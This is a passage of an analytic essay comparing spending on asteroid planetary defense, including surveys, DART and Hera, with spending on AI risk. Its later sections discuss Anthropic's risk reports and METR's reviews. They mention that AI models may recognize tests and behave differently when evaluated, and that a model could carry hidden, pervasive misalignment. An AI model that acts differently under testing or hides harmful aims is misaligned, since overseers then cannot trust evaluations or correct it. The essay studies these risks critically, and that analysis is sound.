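Boslough objects to Rees's calculation because policymakers don't really spend several million dollars per life. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) tests Jones's model in the same way in *Existential AI risk*. She agrees that society should invest heavily against AI risk but doubts that governments will. The usual estimates of the value of a life come from areas like car safety, where nobody expects extinction and a country's spending mostly protects its own people. Asteroids seem to her a closer match for AI risk.

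She puts the yearly chance of an impact that could end civilization at 1 in 700,000. A smaller one that could destroy a city has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so she multiplies that chance by 2%. Together these come to about 2.4 in a million per year. Her guess is that US spending since 2015 has halved the risk, which over ten years makes a reduction of 12 in a million. She estimates the cost, generously, at $3 billion:

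$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones uses a benchmark of $7.5 million, the value of the life an average American would have left ten years from now. She argues that the government would have spent far more if it had applied that benchmark.

The public would apparently have accepted higher spending. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. She considers two explanations for the low spending. People may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower income.

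However, her inputs are questionable. Halving the risk she assumes would save about 400 American lives a year, over four times the National Research Council's 2010 estimate of 91 deaths a year worldwide.

One reason is that she multiplies the chance of a strike on a city by the whole US population. If such a strike killed a million people, preventing half of these strikes would save an expected five lives in ten years, few enough to ignore. Leaving these strikes out raises the cost to $1.2 million per life saved.

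The guess that spending since 2015 halved the risk matters more. Earlier surveys had already removed about 95% of the risk from large asteroids, so DART and later surveys could reduce only the remaining 5%. Halving that 5% would save about 120 American lives in ten years, at a cost of $25 million each.

| Change, each added to those above it | Expected lives saved in ten years | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
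| Chevalier's own inputs | 4,080 Americans | $0.74 million |
| Leave out strikes on single cities | 2,430 Americans | $1.2 million |
| Count only large asteroids not yet found | 120 Americans | $25 million |
| Count lives everywhere | 3,000 people | $1 million |

With the first two corrections, the United States seems to have paid more than three times Jones's benchmark for each American life, which reverses Chevalier's conclusion. Counting people in other countries restores that conclusion, because only about one person in 25 is American.

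Other adjustments also lower the cost. By her account, the government had spent less than $2 billion by 2024, plus about $300 million in 2025. She calls the reduction permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting fifty years would cut every figure in the table to a fifth. But the table also assumes that a large impact kills everyone. If it killed a quarter of humanity, as NASA estimated in 1992, each corrected figure would be four times as high.

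Chevalier also treats the budget as a sign of what the government thinks a life is worth, a problem that better inputs can't fix. If Dreier is right, the budget grew because of plans for astronauts and the needs of a laboratory in Maryland. Nobody seems to have set it by asking how many lives the money would save, so it is weak evidence of what the government would pay to save them.

### Further surveys as insurance

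Alan Harris estimated what further surveys would achieve in a 2012 conference talk, described in *DPS 2012* (Lakdawalla 2012). He expected another 16 years of searching to complete the 140-meter goal for about $1 billion and to lower expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. Saving 31 lives a year for 16 years comes to about 500 lives, at $2 million each. Harris thought this expensive for insurance and said the surveys' real value was scientific.

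It was not expensive by the US government's standards. The Department of Transportation's *VSL Guidance* (2013) set the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012, more than four times Harris's figure. Harris overstates the surveys' benefit by assuming the full reduction from the first year. But he also counts only 16 years of benefit, and a catalogue stays useful for much longer. Over a century, the same reduction would save 3,100 lives at about $320,000 each, not counting the cost of keeping the catalogue up to date.

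At the same meeting, Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenged Harris's assumption that discovering an asteroid is enough to know whether it will hit. Astronomers can usually show quickly that an asteroid will miss, but they can rarely show that one will hit. Chesley's example was 2011 AG5, which at the time had a 0.2% chance of hitting Earth in 2040. It would hit only if it passed through a region of space 365 km wide in 2023. To prevent an impact, a spacecraft would need to shift the asteroid's path by at most 365 km before 2023, but by about 13,000 km, the width of Earth, afterwards.

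Waiting for certainty could therefore make deflection much harder. Chesley proposed waiting for observations in 2013, which had a 90% chance of ruling out an impact. If they instead raised the probability of an impact to 10% or more, Chesley thought NASA should start building a spacecraft, even though the asteroid would probably still miss. Harris's $1 billion doesn't include any money for such missions.

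### Is the new telescope worth its price?

Palley, Jose and colleagues make a more detailed estimate in *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a study for the journal *Management Science*. According to the Darden School of Business, where one of the team teaches, they built a decision tree with more than 200 branches, covering how many asteroids exist, whether one is on course to hit Earth, and what people could do about it. They found that asteroids of 140 meters or less now pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 meters, because astronomers have found almost all of the large ones and almost none of the roughly 150,000 small ones.

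The team then asked how much a life must be worth for two telescopes to justify their cost. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, at an assumed $700 million to build and operate, justifies its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, at $800 million, is justified if a life is worth more than $3 million. Both thresholds are well below the $14.2 million value per life that the US road safety agency has most recently used.

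NEO Surveyor costs more than the study assumes. Its development alone now costs $1.2 billion, which would raise its threshold to about $4.5 million if the threshold rises in proportion to the cost. Rubin costs less than the study assumes, because its builders got their money for other kinds of astronomy and it opened in 2025. *Comparing NEO Search Telescopes* (2015) argues that looking for asteroids with Rubin costs very little extra. It cites simulations in which Rubin reaches the 140-meter goal by itself in about 12 years, and questions whether a space telescope would add much. Palley and colleagues' $3 million threshold addresses that doubt because it applies to adding NEO Surveyor when Rubin is already searching, which mainly means finding asteroids earlier.

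### Whose lives count

Whether planetary defense is underfunded depends more on whose lives the government counts than on the exact value of a life. Harris's figure covers deaths worldwide, and the thresholds from Palley and colleagues presumably do too. Counting only Americans makes every figure about 25 times as high.

| Investment | Value of life needed, all lives counted | Value of life needed, only Americans counted |
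|---|---|---|
| Completing the 140-meter goal (Harris) | $2 million | $50 million |
| Rubin (Palley and colleagues) | $1.18 million | $30 million |
| Adding NEO Surveyor (Palley and colleagues) | $3 million | $75 million |
| Adding NEO Surveyor at $1.2 billion | $4.5 million | $113 million |

If every life is worth the $9 million to $14 million that US agencies use for Americans, the surveys were a good investment, and Congress underfunded them for more than a decade after 2005. If only American lives count, the surveys were not justified on these estimates at any value in official use. However, if a catalogue is credited with a century of benefits, Harris's $50 million falls to about $8 million, which is just low enough to justify the surveys.

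According to Newberry, the best charities save a life for about $3,500. A government that valued foreign lives at the full American figure of $9 million would spend heavily on that kind of work long before it built a space telescope. By that standard asteroid surveys are underfunded, but so is nearly everything else that saves lives abroad, and most of it saves more lives per dollar. Harris may have meant this when he called the surveys expensive.

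The argument that governments neglect asteroids is strongest for the years just after 2005, when NASA had told Congress what the work would cost and received no money for it. The argument is weaker now, because Congress has been paying for the telescope that the law required. The 140-meter goal also has little to do with extinction, since surveys had already found most of the asteroids that threatened civilization before the budget began to grow.

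## Whether the asteroid record tells us anything about AI

Ord and MacAskill take the surveys as a sign that people can manage much larger risks. Chevalier takes the planetary defense budget as a sign that governments won't spend enough on them. Either conclusion carries over to AI only if AI resembles asteroids in the relevant ways. There are obvious reasons to doubt that it does: astronomers can count asteroids, engineers can rehearse a deflection, and nobody makes money from an impact. The two risks may be alike, though, in that the means of protection could itself be dangerous.

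### Measuring the risk

In 2013 Open Philanthropy called asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable", unlike the risk of nuclear war. That is true of how often asteroids hit, because astronomers have two almost independent kinds of evidence. Yeomans used the known objects and their orbits to estimate an interval of 700,000 years between large impacts, and the National Research Council used craters to estimate about a million.

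The harm is much harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy notes that only one impact in recorded history did serious damage, the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, and a later study cut the estimated size of that object from 50–75 meters to 30–40. Chapman's estimate of 155 deaths a year had a range of 36 to 813, which was wide mostly because nobody knows how bad a global catastrophe would be. So even for asteroids, the expected death toll is uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

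For AI, the probability is uncertain as well, because there is no equivalent of the crater record to show how often civilizations lose control of the AI they build. Ord's 1 in 10 is the product of two personal judgments, and the 5% or 10% that Jones cites is the median answer in a survey. Chevalier asks how the public could tell whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability is "subjective and uncertain". She adds that the 2026 US budgets kept planetary defense spending steady while cutting spending on AI risk. One year's budget is weak evidence that measurability caused this difference, especially if Dreier is right about what influences NASA's budget.

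AI companies now publish more detailed assessments, but these also rest on judgment. *Risk Report* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means roughly that a model has harmful aims in most situations and nobody has noticed. The report bases this conclusion on four claims, each stating only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can combine into a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, just as astronomers can estimate completeness by comparing two searches if the searches miss asteroids for different reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, that could undermine several of the four claims at once.

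AI risk also changes quickly, whereas the rate of large impacts hardly changes over a human lifetime. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's separate claims about AI that automates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

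Anyone can download the asteroid catalogue and recalculate an orbit, but outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

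A rough estimate can still justify spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. At that value, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects donors to give in 2026 is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.8 million. If Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high and the real risk is 1 in 1,000, the money would have to remove one part in 1,800 of the risk. Nobody has shown that it would, and in Jones's main scenario, where spending is less effective, the best amount to spend on a risk that size is zero.

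Uncertainty about whether funding reduces the risk therefore matters more than uncertainty about the risk itself. Nobody could say how many deaths the asteroid surveys would prevent, but the completeness figure showed roughly how much of the work was done and how much was left. AI safety has no such figure. It would need one that outsiders can check and that predicts something observable, such as how often models misbehave without causing a catastrophe.

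### Rehearsing the remedy

NASA has tested one way of deflecting an asteroid, which is to hit it with a spacecraft called a kinetic impactor. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) cost about $325 million and targeted Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 151 meters across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA chose a pair because telescopes on Earth can time the smaller asteroid's orbit, which makes even a slight change in its speed easy to detect.

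DART hit Dimorphos on September 26, 2022. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in the orbital period as a success. *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026) reports that the period fell by 33 minutes, from a little under 12 hours.

The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by 4.6%. For a nearly circular orbit, that means the asteroid lost about 1.5% of its speed, or 2.7 millimeters per second. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kg and struck at about 6 km per second, which alone would have changed the asteroid's speed by less than 1 millimeter per second. The rest of the push came from rock and dust that the impact threw back into space, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, as exhaust pushes a rocket. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that researchers still need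 to learn how this effect depends on an asteroid's structure before they can predict what the same method would do to other asteroids.

Europe's Hera probe reached the asteroid pair in November 2026 to see what the collision had done. Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a heap of rocks held together by very weak gravity, and simulations published in 2024 had suggested that DART might have reshaped it without leaving a distinct crater. Hera found that DART had reshaped it and also left a crater, which spans the asteroid's whole width and has flattened the side that DART hit. The boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders, some only a few meters wide, are orbiting the pair. In January 2027 Hera should release two small satellites to study the asteroid's interior and the surrounding dust. By Chevalier's figures, Hera has cost about $398 million,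 more than DART did.

The DART test applies most directly to asteroids about the size of Dimorphos. A push along an asteroid's path around the Sun changes how long each orbit takes, so the shift in its position grows with every orbit. The table shows the effect one DART-sized impact would have if every asteroid responded as Dimorphos did.

| Asteroid size | Mass compared with Dimorphos | Shift per year | Time to shift it by Earth's radius |
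|---|---|---|---|
| 151 m | same | about 250 km | 25 years |
| 1 km | 290 times | 0.9 km | 7,000 years |
| 10 km | 290,000 times | 0.9 m | 7 million years |

Several heavier and faster spacecraft could do better, but they would not make up a factor of 290,000. In a 2006 deflection study quoted by Open Philanthropy, NASA rated nuclear explosions near an asteroid as 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it considered. Nobody has tested a nuclear explosion on an asteroid. NASA also found that existing or planned rockets could not reach 30% to 80% of potentially hazardous objects without special measures, such as assembling the spacecraft in orbit.

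According to the same study, deflection campaigns might also have to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than existing space missions. Sending several spacecraft would help if their failures were unrelated. For example, if each of three had a one in ten chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a thousand. Extra spacecraft would help much less if engineers had misjudged how the asteroid would respond, which they could easily do after only one test on one rubble-pile asteroid.

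AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can try a safety measure on the system they mean to release, and repeat the test thousands of times for far less than the $325 million spent on DART. But an AI model, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently in a test. Anthropic also warns that capabilities and behavior may change suddenly as models get larger, whereas engineers who scale up from DART at least know how mass affects the result.

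The evidence so far is not encouraging. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or on training meant to give models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

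It is reassuring if current AI models are not capable enough to do much damage, but that is not evidence that anyone could control more capable ones, just as an asteroid's small size is not evidence that anyone could deflect a larger one. The reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

The closest thing to DART in Anthropic's report is an argument from "adversarially-designed training processes", which presumably means deliberately training a model to be misaligned to see whether the company's methods catch it. Anthropic concludes from this only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A more convincing test would give outside auditors a mix of normal and deliberately corrupted models without telling them which were which. If the auditors could reliably identify the corrupted ones, and could still do so as models improved, AI safety would have a result comparable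 to DART's.

### Who profits from the hazard

Companies and states expect to earn a great deal from AI, whereas nobody earns anything from an asteroid on course for Earth. Chevalier thinks this difference will make it harder to get countries to pay for safety. The United States and Europe already pay for almost all planetary defense while everyone benefits, and she expects other countries to free ride on AI safety research in the same way. She also describes a worse case, in which the United States restricts its own AI development and other countries take more risks in response because they want the economic gains.

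The asteroid record is relevant to the first of these problems but not to the second. One country can search the whole sky for everyone, and by Newberry's figures the surveys were worth their cost to the United States even without counting the benefit to other countries. Economists use the term "best-shot public good" for something that a single provider can supply to everyone. Safety research could be one too, if developers publish their methods and rivals adopt them.

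Restraint in AI development is closer to what economists call a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer can undo what the others achieve. Planetary defense offers no precedent for it, since no country had to give up anything valuable for the surveys to succeed. Chevalier points to good cooperation between NASA and Europe, with American scientists working on Hera, but sharing data from a harmless asteroid is much easier than agreeing to give up income.

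People build AI and can choose how to build it, which they can't do with asteroids. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his company's strategy on this. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues for a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for the rest by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He says several of Anthropic's safety measures were "very costly to us commercially", including strong safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. He also cites the company's support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

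Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had listed reasons to doubt the strategy. These included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic may have paid for safety measures it could have skipped and also found that it couldn't risk promising to stop alone. Chevalier's argument predicts the second. It would count against her argument if rival companies copied the costly measures without being legally required to, and kept them even when that lost them customers.

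### Turning the remedy into a weapon

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. They wrote that deploying it too early might create a danger that "dwarfs that posed by the objects themselves". *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, traces the worry to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s.

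The argument depends on how rare large impacts are. A perfect deflection system could remove only the natural risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 1.5 million per century for asteroids over 10 km. It would do net harm if it raised the chance of someone steering such an asteroid into Earth by more than that. The surveys further weaken the case for building such a system today, because they show that there is almost no natural risk from asteroids of that size left to remove.

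Ord acknowledges the problem in *The Precipice*. Fin Moorhouse went further in a profile of space governance for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Citing Sagan, he wrote that deliberate deflection "could pose the greatest threat to Earth from space this century".

Founders Pledge replies that deflecting an asteroid is much easier than aiming one. A defender only needs the asteroid to miss Earth, but an attacker has to hit Earth, and probably a particular part of it, while other countries try to deflect the asteroid again. Such a weapon would also be slow, hard to hide and usable only once. A state with nuclear weapons would gain little from it, and a group bent on mass killing would find biological weapons cheaper.

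Founders Pledge also quotes a RAND analysis that is less reassuring about small asteroids. An attacker might need to wait only a month or two for one that could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. But the asteroid would take months at best to arrive after the attacker decided to use it, and the analysis concluded that countries with nuclear arsenals would have little interest in such a weapon.

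For large asteroids, DART's result supports the reply. If a similar spacecraft can shift a 1 km asteroid by less than a kilometer a year, an attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to Earth. The surveys would probably have found it, and other governments would be watching it.

The reply is weaker on motives. Founders Pledge concedes that states sometimes build weapons with little military use, as the Soviet Union did with some biological weapons. It also expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, because moving asteroids might then be routine and an attacker would not have to live on the planet it hit. Another version of the essay, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB means "small solar system body"), considers whether hackers could take over a real deflection mission. They would face the same difficulty in aiming. By December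 2024, 80,000 Hours had revised its profile to reflect these arguments.

Sagan and Ostro objected to deploying deflection technology prematurely. The surveys make it easier to wait because they would probably give decades of warning of a large impact. But deflection can become much harder with time, as in Chesley's example of 2011 AG5. How long governments can safely wait depends on how quickly they could build a deflection system and how much each new system improves the ability to aim asteroids.

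AI safety work may have a similar problem. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted information from METR's assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, evidence about how fast AI is speeding up AI research could also help people speed it up. But a company has commercial reasons to keep such information from rivals anyway, so the redactions don't show that the danger is real.

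Amodei's strategy is a closer parallel. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that the race to the top works much better if the company practicing it is at the frontier, which means building some of the world's most capable AI to make AI safer. Sagan and Ostro could recommend waiting because asteroids would not become more dangerous in the meantime. Amodei's case is strongest if other companies would build equally capable AI anyway, and weakest if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes them build it sooner.
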